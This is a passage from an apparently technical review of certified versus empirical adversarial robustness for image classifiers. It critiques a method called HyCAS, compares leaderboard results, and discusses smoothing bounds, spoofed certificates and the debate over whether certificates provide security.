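The main text states that a network built by stacking blocks, each at most 2-Lipschitz, is itself at most 2-Lipschitz. That does not follow, because the blocks' constants multiply, so the bound for k blocks is 2^k, or 1,024 for ten. A network can reach this bound if every mask entry is 1 and the rest of each block preserves distances, because every block then doubles the perturbation. A ResNet-110 has about 109 convolutions to replace, which gives a bound of around 10³³.

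The appendix includes a correction, but it does not increase the radius. After training, the algorithm multiplies the bounds for all the blocks to get L_net, then scales the last layer by 2/L_net if L_net exceeds 2. This reduces the network's constant to 2 if the block bounds are correct, but it shrinks the margin by the same factor. With ten blocks and a margin of 2, the scaled margin is 2/512 = 0.0039 and the radius is about 0.001. The ordinary margin certificate gives the same radius without rescaling, 2/(2 × 1,024). The appendix also mentions scaling the residual blocks, but gives no factors that would keep the product at 2.

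The proof for a single block has a gap as well. It bounds the change in each channel of the combined output by twice the input change, then takes the maximum over channels, but the ℓ2 norm depends on the sum of the squared changes in all channels. Suppose each of three streams copies the same input number x into a different channel, and the weights select that channel from that stream. Each stream has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the combined output (x, x, x) changes by √3 times as much as x. One version of the block also adds attention noise after combining the streams, which can double the change again.

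### HyCAS's certified results

The next table gives HyCAS's reported certified accuracy (%) at several ℓ2 radii.

| Dataset and σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 85.4 | 56.7 | 36.5 | 22.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 80.7 | 54.8 | 36.8 | 23.4 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 72.3 | 55.6 | 40.7 | 29.7 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 69.2 | 53.9 | 41.1 | 32.7 | 24.8 |

With the stated 100,000 samples, the largest radius a majority vote can certify is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.91 at σ = 0.5. The table's results beyond those limits must therefore depend on the margin certificate, and so on the unproved constant of 2. According to the paper, HyCAS is certified through the margin, which puts the smaller radii in doubt too. Separate results for the vote would show how much of the table has a valid proof.

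The certification algorithm has another problem because it returns whichever of the two certificates has the larger radius. The vote and the margin may give different labels, so a small perturbation can change which certificate has the larger radius, and therefore the label, even if each certificate is valid on its own. Choosing the noise level separately for each image to get the largest radius fails for the same reason.

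The comparison with ordinary smoothing on ImageNet also appears to contain an error. At σ = 0.5, the paper lists smoothing's accuracy as 45.9% at a radius of 0.25, 36.8% at 0.5 and 0% at 1. Cohen and colleagues measured 46% at 0.5 and 37% at 1, so the paper's figures seem to be in the wrong columns. If so, HyCAS's apparent lead of 41 points at radius 1 would shrink to about 4. Its reported accuracy at that radius is also below the 54.3% that diffusion denoised smoothing certifies.

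### HyCAS under attack

For the empirical tests, the HyCAS networks also went through adversarial training. On NIH-CXR, a set of chest X-rays, their accuracy was 89.5% on clean images and 86.9% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 89.1% and 74.2% for ordinary adversarial training. On HAM10000, a set of skin images, HyCAS had 65.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 63.3% for the best competing random defence and 54.2% for adversarial training.

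These attacks did not average over the internal noise. The HyCAS paper says that the noise stayed fixed while the attack built each adversarial example, and argues that this kept the gradients well defined. If the network then classifies the image with fresh noise, the attack has optimised against a different network from the one being tested. If the network keeps the same noise, the test measures one fixed network and reveals little about the random defence. An attack like Croce and Hein's, which averages many gradients at every step, would show how much of the lead over adversarial training is real.

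The defence is also slow. Converting a ResNet-110 to HyCAS raised the time for one pass on a CIFAR-10 image from 0.33 to 5.14 milliseconds, and averaging gradients or certifying an image multiplies that time by the number of noise draws.

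## How large the gap is between certified and empirical robustness, and why

On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the highest accuracy under attack is 73.71%, while the highest certified accuracy is 41.78%. Researchers often call such a difference the gap between empirical and certified robustness, but the phrase can refer to two quantities. The proof gap is the difference between one model's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy. The leaderboard gap is the difference between the highest accuracy under attack and the highest certified accuracy across all models. Because these two results come from different networks, the leaderboard gap also includes any accuracy the certified model's designers gave up to make its robustness provable.

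### The leaderboard gap at matched budgets

The accuracies under attack in the table come from the April 2026 listing of RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up. The ℓ∞ leader on CIFAR-10 is a network by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024). The ℓ2 leader comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), and the ImageNet leader from *MIMIR* (2023). MeanSparse ranks below all three once its best known accuracy is counted. A dash marks a missing figure.

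| Budget | Model | Year | Clean | Certified | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68 | – | 73.71 |
| | SortNet, generated images | 2023 | 54.75 | 41.78 | – |
| | AD-CERT | 2026 | 53.69 | 35.84 | 36.69 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | *Better Diffusion Models* | 2023 | 95.54 | – | 84.97 |
| | Diffusion denoised smoothing, fine-tuned | 2022 | – | 65.5 | – |
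| | The same without fine-tuning, σ = 0.25 | 2025 | 86.61 | 57.02 | – |
| | LipNeXt, generated images | 2026 | 92.7 | at most 55.8 | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | *MIMIR* | 2023 | 78.62 | – | 59.68 |
| | Diffusion denoised smoothing, σ = 1 | 2025 | 56.0 | 0 | – |

The 2025 rows use measurements from Sun and colleagues' paper on dual smoothing. LipNeXt's certified figure is an upper limit because Hu and colleagues certified it at a smaller radius, 0.42, and certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius. The ImageNet figure is zero because of the sampling ceiling. With σ = 1 and 10,000 noisy copies, no image can be certified at an ℓ2 radius above 3.20, and this budget needs 6.09.

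The leaderboard gap is therefore 31.9 points at the ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 and 19.5 at the ℓ2 budget. Hedayatnia and colleagues' 2025 improvement on denoised smoothing may have narrowed the ℓ2 gap somewhat. No smoothed classifier has an AutoAttack score in the table, partly because RobustBench accepts only models that always return the same output for a given input.

### Accuracy given up to make a network provable

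AD-CERT has all three figures, so its distance from the RobustBench leader can be split into parts. It trails by 37.9 points:

- Lower clean accuracy accounts for 20.0 points. The leader classifies 73.71% of images correctly under attack, and AD-CERT classifies only 53.69% correctly with no attack at all.
- AutoAttack accounts for another 17.0 points, by breaking images that AD-CERT had classified correctly.
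- The last 0.85 points are images that AutoAttack could not break and the verifier could not certify.

Better proofs could add at most 0.85 points. SortNet loses less, but 19.0 of its 31.9 points are also a shortfall in clean accuracy.

Some of this shortfall comes from the size of the networks and the amount of training data. To compare methods on equal terms, *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with each method and tuned each method's settings. The next table gives some of its CIFAR-10 results. PGD and EDAC are forms of adversarial training, and IBP and MTL-IBP are forms of certified training.

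| Training | ℓ∞ budget | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| EDAC | 2/255 | 89.18 | 72.42 | about 0 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 |
| EDAC | 8/255 | 78.95 | 42.48 | about 0 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

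With the architecture fixed, the gap between the best attacked and the best certified accuracy is only 7.1 points at 8/255 and 8.0 points at 2/255. The other 31 points between EDAC and the RobustBench leader come from larger networks, more data and better training. RobustBench lists three versions of the same large network, WideResNet-70-16, that show the effect of data and training. Its accuracy under attack was 57.14% in 2020 without extra data, 66.10% in 2021 with generated images, and 70.69% in 2023 with images from a better generator.

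Certified training for ℓ∞ budgets has gained much less from the same resources. Ten million generated images raised SortNet's certified accuracy by 1.4 points. Larger networks are a problem for IBP because its errors grow from layer to layer. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tried to train an 18-layer residual network so that IBP could certify it at 8/255. They used MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss, but could certify almost nothing. The IBP loss can start out enormous on a deep network. If it is 10,000 with a weight of 0.1, and the adversarial loss is 1, the average is about 1,001 and the adversarial loss hardly matters. A much smaller weight avoids this but leaves the IBP loss with little influence later in training.

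A variant called Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses instead:

loss = (adversarial loss)^(1−α) · (IBP loss)^α

With α = 0.1, the same two losses give 10,000^0.1, or about 2.5. Exp-IBP reached almost 20% certified accuracy on the residual network, but its accuracy under attack fell substantially.

### The proof gap in certified and adversarially trained networks

MTL-IBP's proof gap is only 0.6 points at 8/255 and 3.3 points at 2/255. Mao and colleagues suggest that such gaps are likely small because certified training leaves fewer unstable ReLU neurons. A neuron is unstable if some perturbations within the budget switch it on and others switch it off. Each switch puts a kink in the network's output, which makes the worst perturbation harder to find and multiplies the cases a verifier must check. On handwritten digits, they sampled 50 perturbations per image and counted the neurons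 that switched. A network trained with IBP had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with EDAC.

For the adversarially trained networks, the proof gap is almost as large as their accuracy under attack. The entry "about 0" means that the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so the networks may still have some true robustness. Ten failures are also weak evidence about the whole test set. If the verifier could certify a quarter of all images, it would still fail on ten in a row about 6% of the time.

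Mao and colleagues tested the adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack, but the certified ones with PGD plus the verifier's search for counterexamples. They found the two tests about equally strong, with the second slightly stronger on certified networks.

### The undecided images of smoothed classifiers

Lost clean accuracy cannot explain the ℓ2 gap in the same way. Denoised smoothing without fine-tuning classifies 86.61% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, slightly more than the RobustBench leader does under attack, but certifies only 57.02% at a radius of 0.5. The remaining 29.6% are classified correctly but not certified, and each may be either vulnerable or robust but unproven.

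Smoothing reduces accuracy. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) describes a trade-off between certification and accuracy, and in the matched table the smoothed model's clean accuracy is 8.9 points below that of the ℓ2 leader. This gap is much smaller than the roughly 40 points between AD-CERT and the ℓ∞ leader.

Sampling error explains very little of the undecided share. To certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, p_A must be at least 97.7%. With 10,000 noisy copies, the statistical lower bound reaches that level if about 98.2% of the copies agree. Unlimited sampling would therefore certify only the additional images whose p_A lies between 97.7% and about 98.2%.

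Two main explanations for the gap remain. Researchers' attacks may have been too weak, or the proof may be too conservative because it assumes the worst base classifier consistent with p_A.

### Black-box attacks on a smoothed classifier

In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) found that the average successful perturbation was at least 30 times as long as the certified radius. They attacked a smoothed ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images with three black-box methods, RayS, SurFree and HopSkipJump. The attacker saw only the predicted label and could make up to 2,000 queries per image.

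That factor reflects weak attacks as well as a loose proof. All three attacks use binary search to find the decision boundary between a clean image and a misclassified one. Near the boundary, the votes are almost tied, so fresh noise can change the label from one query to the next and mislead the search. HopSkipJump sometimes crashed as a result. Maho and colleagues found that all three attacks did worse when the defence used fewer noisy copies, because this made the labels near the boundary more random.

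Fewer copies make it harder for this kind of attacker to locate the boundary, but they cannot make the underlying smoothed classifier more robust. An attacker with the weights could average gradients over the noise and would probably succeed with much smaller perturbations.

Larger certified radii did not go with greater measured robustness either. Maho and colleagues also smoothed a version of the network trained on noisy images, with σ = 0.25. It had larger certified radii than the ordinary ResNet-50 smoothed with σ = 0.15, but about the same accuracy and robustness to attack. Against the RayS attack, it did worse than the unsmoothed ordinary network.

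There is some evidence that the proof's worst case, a flat decision boundary, is pessimistic. If the region of the wrong class bulges towards the image, smoothing shrinks the bulge and moves the boundary further away, but if the boundary curves around the image, smoothing moves it closer. One experiment followed the line from a photograph to an adversarial example on the base classifier's boundary and continued along it. The smoothed prediction did not change until about 4.0 beyond that point. The experiment tested only this direction, which was chosen for the base classifier, so a direct attack on the smoothed classifier might reach its boundary sooner.

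### Adding a Lipschitz constant to the smoothing bound

The tightness theorem rules out a larger radius only if the tester knows nothing about the base classifier except its vote shares. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) also assume that the network's output has a Lipschitz constant of L. They average the network's class probabilities instead of counting votes, because a vote jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

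The worst case in the standard proof is a sudden step, where the output for class A falls from 1 to 0 at a flat boundary. An output with Lipschitz constant L needs a distance of at least 1/L to fall that far. The worst case therefore becomes a ramp, and the average over noisy copies changes more slowly. In Salman and colleagues' proof, the transformed score Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. With the ramp, this rate becomes

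K = L · [ Φ((s + 1/L)/σ) − Φ(s/σ) ] / φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and s is the position of one end of the ramp, chosen so that the average over the noise equals p_A. For two classes, the new radius is Φ⁻¹(p_A)/K. As L grows, the ramp steepens into a step and K approaches 1/σ, which gives back the ordinary radius.

With L = 4, σ = 0.12 and p_A = 0.9, K falls from 8.3 to 7.2 and the radius rises from 0.154 to 0.177. The gain depends on how wide the ramp is relative to the noise, so at σ = 0.5 the same network's radius rises by only about 1%, from 0.641 to 0.647.

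Delattre and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a LiResNet trained with noise of σ = 0.5 and smoothed with σ = 0.12. Certified accuracy calculated with the new radius came closer to the model's accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. They present this as an explanation of the gap, since the new radius is not a guarantee. They estimated L by using gradient ascent to search for the point near the image where the network is steepest. If the search misses that point, the estimate of L can be too low, which makes the radius too large.

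Their published local constants also cover only distances up to 0.15. The noisy copies are typically about 6.7 away at σ = 0.12, so a proof would need a value of L that holds at that distance too.

The attack was also weak because it did not target the smoothed classifier, so Delattre and colleagues expect the measured accuracy to be slightly too high. The estimated radius and the measured robustness may both be overestimates, so their agreement is weak evidence of where the true value lies.

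### Local constants and layer products

A proved value of L would make the new radius a certificate, and multiplying the layers' constants is the way to get one that takes the least computation. Delattre and colleagues compared this product with their local estimates.

| Network | Training noise σ | Estimated local constant | Product of layer constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 |
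| LiResNet | 0.12 | 11 | 13 |
| LiResNet | 0.25 | 7.9 | 9 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | 2.34 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.12 | 27 | 1.03 × 10¹² |
| ResNet-110 | 0.25 | 25 | 3.19 × 10¹² |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.71 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.32 × 10¹¹ |

Training an ordinary ResNet-110 with noise of σ = 1 lowers its estimated local Lipschitz constant from 235 to 3.8, but the product of its layers' constants, already enormous, rises. Noise training makes the final output steadier without limiting the constant of any single layer.

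Suppose the noise-trained ResNet-110 gives one class a probability of 1 and all others 0, the largest possible margin. With the product as the Lipschitz constant, the ordinary margin certificate gives a radius of about 5 × 10⁻¹². With a constant of 3.8, it would give 0.19, but 3.8 is only an estimate.

LiResNet's design keeps the product close to the estimate. For the version trained at σ = 0.5, the new smoothing radius could use the product of 6 instead of the estimate of 4. In the earlier example, this would give a valid radius of about 0.165, still 7% above the standard 0.154. Ordinary networks have no such replacement. Even a proved constant of 3.8 would lengthen the ResNet-110's smoothing radius by less than 1% at σ = 1, because the noise is much wider than the ramp.

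### Using the gradient of the smoothed score

The noisy copies contain more information than the vote shares. They also show how quickly p_A changes as the image moves. The gradient of p_A is

∇p_A(x) = E[ η · 1(f(x + η) = A) ] / σ²

where the indicator 1(·) equals 1 if the base classifier returns A and 0 otherwise. A tester can estimate it by averaging the noise vectors, counting those of the other classes as zero, and dividing by σ². Mohapatra and colleagues proposed certificates that use such information in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020).

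Measuring the gradient can increase the certified radius because the half-space in the standard proof has the steepest gradient possible for its p_A. A smaller measured gradient rules out this half-space. When the gradient is zero, the worst remaining region for class A is a band between two parallel boundaries, with the image halfway between them. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, each boundary is 1.645σ from the image, and the certified radius grows from 0.64 to 0.82.

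Using the gradient also improves the certificate in Cohen and colleagues' example on the number line, where the true radius is infinite. The gradient at the input is zero by symmetry, and this fact raises the certified radius from 0.1 to 0.43. The gap is still infinite because the value and slope at one point do not determine the whole decision region.

On CIFAR-10, this method would help most if the gradient were zero for every image. At σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.5 would then require a p_A of 95.4% instead of 97.7%, so images with an ordinary radius of at least 0.42 would qualify. In Sun and colleagues' results, certified accuracy falls from 57.02% at a radius of 0.5 to 35.30% at 0.75. If it falls equally fast just below 0.5, using the gradient would add about 7 points, roughly a quarter of the 29.6 points that are undecided. In practice the gain would be smaller, because most gradients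 are not zero and the tester must also allow for error in estimating a gradient with 3,072 components.

Most of the undecided images would therefore remain undecided. Certifying them would require more detailed knowledge of the base classifier, and a strong attack on the smoothed classifier might show that many are vulnerable.

### Can certified training improve empirical robustness?

De Palma, Durand and colleagues tested whether certified training could improve empirical robustness if they tuned it for that purpose. Researchers commonly assume that it sacrifices empirical robustness for provability, because the best certified networks do poorly on the leaderboard.

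Adversarial training on single-step attacks takes much less computation than training on PGD, but the network can suddenly learn to resist only the single-step attack. Its accuracy under PGD then drops to almost zero, a known failure called catastrophic overfitting. In experiments with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, this happened about halfway through training at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and by the third of 30 passes through the data at 24/255.

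Catastrophic overfitting is closely linked to strong nonlinearity in the network within the perturbation budget, which makes the gradient at the clean image a poor guide to the worst perturbation. Networks with small IBP boxes tend to be closer to linear within that budget. De Palma and colleagues found that adversarial training with more attack steps produced a lower IBP loss, even though the training never used that loss.

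Adding an IBP term to single-step training prevented the failure at both budgets. At 24/255, with a stronger single-step attack that starts from random noise, certified training was also faster than five-step PGD training and gave higher accuracy under AutoAttack. This held in only some of the settings tested, and 24/255 is three times the usual budget.

They also designed ForwAbs, a substitute for the IBP loss that takes less computation. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, removes the activation functions and passes the width of the input box through the network once. For the layer with outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and a budget of 0.2, both inputs have a width of 0.4, so ForwAbs gives both outputs a width of 0.8. IBP gives the second output a width of 0.6, because ReLU cuts off its negative part. ForwAbs is looser, but penalising its widths also prevented catastrophic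 overfitting.

On shallower networks with longer training, plain IBP beat ten-step PGD training at large perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues' results partly agree. At 8/255, SABR, their most accurate certified method under attack, kept 36.11% accuracy, compared with 35.93% for PGD training. But EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, kept 42.48% on the same architecture. At 2/255, even ordinary PGD training was 4.7 points ahead of the best certified method.

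## What a certificate covers and what it leaves out

A robustness certificate for a single image proves that the model gives the same label to every image within a stated distance of it, measured in a stated norm. With smoothing, there is a small chance that this claim is false. The proof does not use the image's true label.

### Wrong predictions with valid certificates

Suppose a base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "gibbon". At σ = 0.5, the radius formula gives 0.64, the same radius it would give if 90% had been labelled "panda". The certificate correctly guarantees that no perturbation shorter than 0.64 can change the label from "gibbon", even though that label is wrong.

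Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class with probability 0.75. At σ = 0.5, every image gets a certified radius of 0.34, but the classifier is right only 10% of the time on ten equally common classes.

An attacker can also search for regions of images that a network provably misclassifies. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, ran an ordinary attack many times, drew a box around the adversarial examples it found, and shrank the box until a verifier proved that every image inside got the wrong class. On a CIFAR-10 network, this took about two minutes and produced boxes containing around 10⁵⁷³ adversarial images.

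Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so it excludes wrong predictions that have a certificate. But measuring it requires labelled images, and images that arrive after deployment have no labels.

### From the test set to the next image

Certified accuracy is an average over a test set, so it does not determine the certified radius of any particular image. If a model certifies 54% of test images at a radius of 1, a new image may have a certified radius of 1.5 or none at all.

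Mangal and colleagues proved that, over the whole distribution of images, accuracy under any attack within the budget is at least as high as certified accuracy. A test set only estimates certified accuracy over that distribution. If it is 54% on 500 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true figure is at least 48.5%. With 10,000 images, this lower bound rises to 52.8%. The theorem also assumes that the clean images behind future inputs resemble the test images, and that no perturbation within the budget changes an image's true label.

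To protect a particular image, the system has to certify the version it receives, which an attacker may already have perturbed. If the received image has a certified radius of at least ε, the ball around it contains the clean image that an attacker with budget ε started from. The attack therefore has not changed the label. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes the standard use of a certificate as accepting the prediction if the radius is large enough and abstaining otherwise.

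This rule needs larger radii than the usual test-set figures suggest. Moving the input by ε can shrink its smoothing radius by as much as ε, so a clean image needs a radius of 2ε to guarantee that the system will accept it after an attack. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet tests at σ = 0.5, smoothing certified 64.4% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at a radius of 1. Against perturbations of up to 0.5, the smoothed prediction is therefore correct on at least 64.4% of images, but the system is guaranteed to accept only 52.4%, even ignoring sampling error. *MRCert* (2026), which presents a defence against attacks that alter a small patch of the image, reports separate guarantees for certifying clean and attacked inputs.

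A certificate also applies only to one set of weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. All were about 99.4% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, a verifier certified an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, but the standard deviation across networks was 28.9 percentage points.

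Le and Cao note that this spread exceeds the improvements reported in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The comparison is not quite fair, because their networks had ordinary training, which does nothing to make proofs easier, and results from certified training may well vary less. Choosing the best-scoring seed is not a safe remedy. On images of frost on Mars, the correlation between networks' certified shares on the two halves of the test set fell as low as 0.31, although each half had only 50 images.

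### Spoofed certificates

An attacker who is not confined to the certified ball can aim for a wrong label that comes with a certificate. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which does this. Against a smoothed classifier, it adds the same perturbation to 400 noisy copies of the image and adjusts that perturbation so that the base classifier gives every copy the same wrong class, which gives the wrong label a large certified radius.

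The attack has no limit on the perturbation's length. Three penalties keep it inconspicuous instead:

- One penalises differences between neighbouring pixels of the perturbation, which keeps it smooth.
- Another penalises a large average change in any colour channel.
- The last penalises differences between the changes to red, green and blue, so that the attack mostly lightens or darkens the picture.

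The table compares the average certified radii of natural images with those of attacked images that got a wrong label.

| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

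At every noise level on CIFAR-10, the attack produced wrong labels with larger certified radii than those of the natural images. On ImageNet, it did so only at σ = 0.25, and by a small margin, though Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes there to save computation.

Attacks also worked against networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a form of certified training based on interval bounds. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, nine small networks certified a wrong label for 33% of attacked images on average, and the right label for only 28% of natural images.

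All of these certificates are true. Two certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, because an image in both would need two labels. If a natural image has a certified radius of 0.47 and its attacked version has one of 0.65, the two must be at least 1.12 apart. The attack succeeds by making a change much larger than the certificate covers, but of a kind that people overlook.

*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2025) describes GhostCert, an attack that makes much smaller changes than the Shadow Attack. It divides the picture into natural regions and perturbs only those that most influence the classifier. In one ImageNet example, the original image had a radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack got a wrong label with a radius of 1.14 by using a perturbation of length 13.28. GhostCert got a wrong label with a radius of 1.23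 by using a perturbation of length 4, so a large radius is no evidence that a label is correct. With the 1,000 noisy copies that Vo and colleagues used, 1.23 is the largest radius possible at σ = 0.5, so at that noise level every copy must have received the wrong label.

Vo and colleagues' headline success rates are harder to interpret because they formally define success as any loss of an image's original certified label, even if the classifier merely abstains. Against DensePure, which applies smoothing to a diffusion denoiser followed by a classifier, they report success on 30% to 100% of images, depending on the settings. Their targeted attacks succeed only if the classifier certifies a wrong class chosen in advance. By that stricter measure, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% of images against an ensemble of three smoothed networks at σ = 0.25.

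### Perturbations that change the true label

A perturbation inside the certified ball can also cause an error by changing the class people see in the picture while the model's prediction stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied these invariance-based adversarial examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

Suppose the shortest perturbation that turns an image into a recognisable member of another class has length ε*. If a classifier labels the original image correctly, and a certificate guarantees that the label stays the same throughout a ball of radius larger than ε* around it, then the classifier must mislabel the changed image.

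To find such perturbations for handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues took training images of other digits, rotated and shifted them slightly, and used the transformed image closest to the original as a guide. They also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatically made images and 88% of the handmade ones.

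One of the models they tested had a certified accuracy of 87% at this budget. It kept the original label on 96% of the automatically made images, as the certificate would suggest, but its labels matched the human labels on only 63%. On the handmade images, they matched on 12%. The proof was correct, but the assumption that the true label stays the same throughout the ball was false.

Ordinary adversarial training had a similar effect. Among the images that people assigned to a new class after perturbation with a budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label to 33% and an adversarially trained network gave it to none.

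A budget of 0.4 is about thirteen times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so these results do not show that the customary budgets are too large. The margin above them is limited, though. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. They also replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet image using an ℓ2 perturbation of length 19, and a smaller object would need a smaller perturbation.

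A better measure of distance is hard to find. If a measure always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, giving each image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour would classify every image correctly. Building such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

### The argument that certificates do not yet provide security

Cullen and colleagues' 2025 position paper collects these problems into a broader criticism: certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

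Cullen and colleagues mainly argue that a certificate does not reveal whether someone has tampered with an image, because attacked images can have certificates too. They conclude that only the absence of a certificate gives reliable, actionable information. The spoofed certificates show that this is true against an attacker without a fixed budget. The conclusion is too strong when the attacker's budget ε is known, because a radius of at least ε then means the attack cannot have changed the label. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label is stable in this case, but point out that it may still be wrong.

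They also argue that published radii help attackers. The evidence comes from an earlier paper by much the same group, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*. Their attack uses certificates in two stages:

1. While the label is still correct, the radius shows how far the attacker can move without any chance of success. The attack skips this distance and takes a step slightly longer than the radius.
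2. Once the label is wrong, its certificate shows how far the attacker can move back towards the original image without losing the wrong label. Repeating this shortens the perturbation.

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the new attack's successful perturbations had a median length of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for PGD, and the attack took about a quarter as long as PGD. On ImageNet, the medians were 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for PGD. However, the new attack succeeded on only 63% of ImageNet images and PGD on 82%, so part of the difference may come from harder images on which only PGD succeeded.

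Cullen and colleagues advise releasing only the predicted class, because anyone who knows σ can calculate the certified radius from the vote shares. This makes attacks harder for outsiders but does not protect against white-box attackers, who can run the certification themselves. The certificates remain valid because every successful perturbation is longer than the radius.

The position paper also argues that attackers may use a different norm from the one in the certificate, or rotate the image, which norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover. It criticises the evidence available to users because researchers rarely compare the drawbacks of smoothing, interval bounds and Lipschitz networks on equal terms, and because a radius of 2 means little to someone who doesn't know how far apart the images in their own application are.

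Finally, a certificate can be wrong even if the theorem behind it is sound. Rounding can invalidate a smoothing certificate, and software bugs can invalidate certificates too. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bug in an earlier program for certifying Lipschitz networks. An attacker who chose a model's initial weights could make the program certify images that were not robust, even after the user had trained the model for robustness. The paper presents a replacement with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

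All these arguments stem from a worry about "security theater". People who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other precautions. Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but think the false confidence could outweigh the benefit. They give no evidence on how users interpret certificates, so this part of their case remains a plausible conjecture.

### The case for a limited but exact promise

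Mangal and colleagues had defended certification two years earlier. Like Carlini and colleagues, they treat robustness within a norm ball as a minimum requirement, even though real attackers need not stay inside it.

The ball is also useful because it can be defined exactly, whereas nobody can write down the set of all images that look the same to a person. A second network could measure similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and a proof that relied on the second would then be worthless.

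The main reason given for preferring certificates is that a proof also covers future attacks, whereas the test results for the prototype and Max-Mahalanobis defences did not hold up against stronger attacks. The spoofing attacks do not undermine this reason, because they went outside the stated ball and every certificate remained valid within it.

This reply answers the claim that certificates are worthless, but people may still misread them. The two sides mostly agree on what the theorems prove but differ on how useful such a narrow guarantee is in a real system. That depends on whether the operator can state a realistic perturbation budget and has other defences against attackers who exceed it.

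Practical use also depends on how much computation certification requires. In 2023, Mangal and colleagues wrote that certified defences were not widely adopted, and they considered smoothing too computationally demanding to certify images as they arrive. In November 2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* still described the roughly 2,000 model runs per input as often too many for deployment. Mangal and colleagues favour Lipschitz networks, which are much faster but certify far fewer ImageNet images at a radius of 1.
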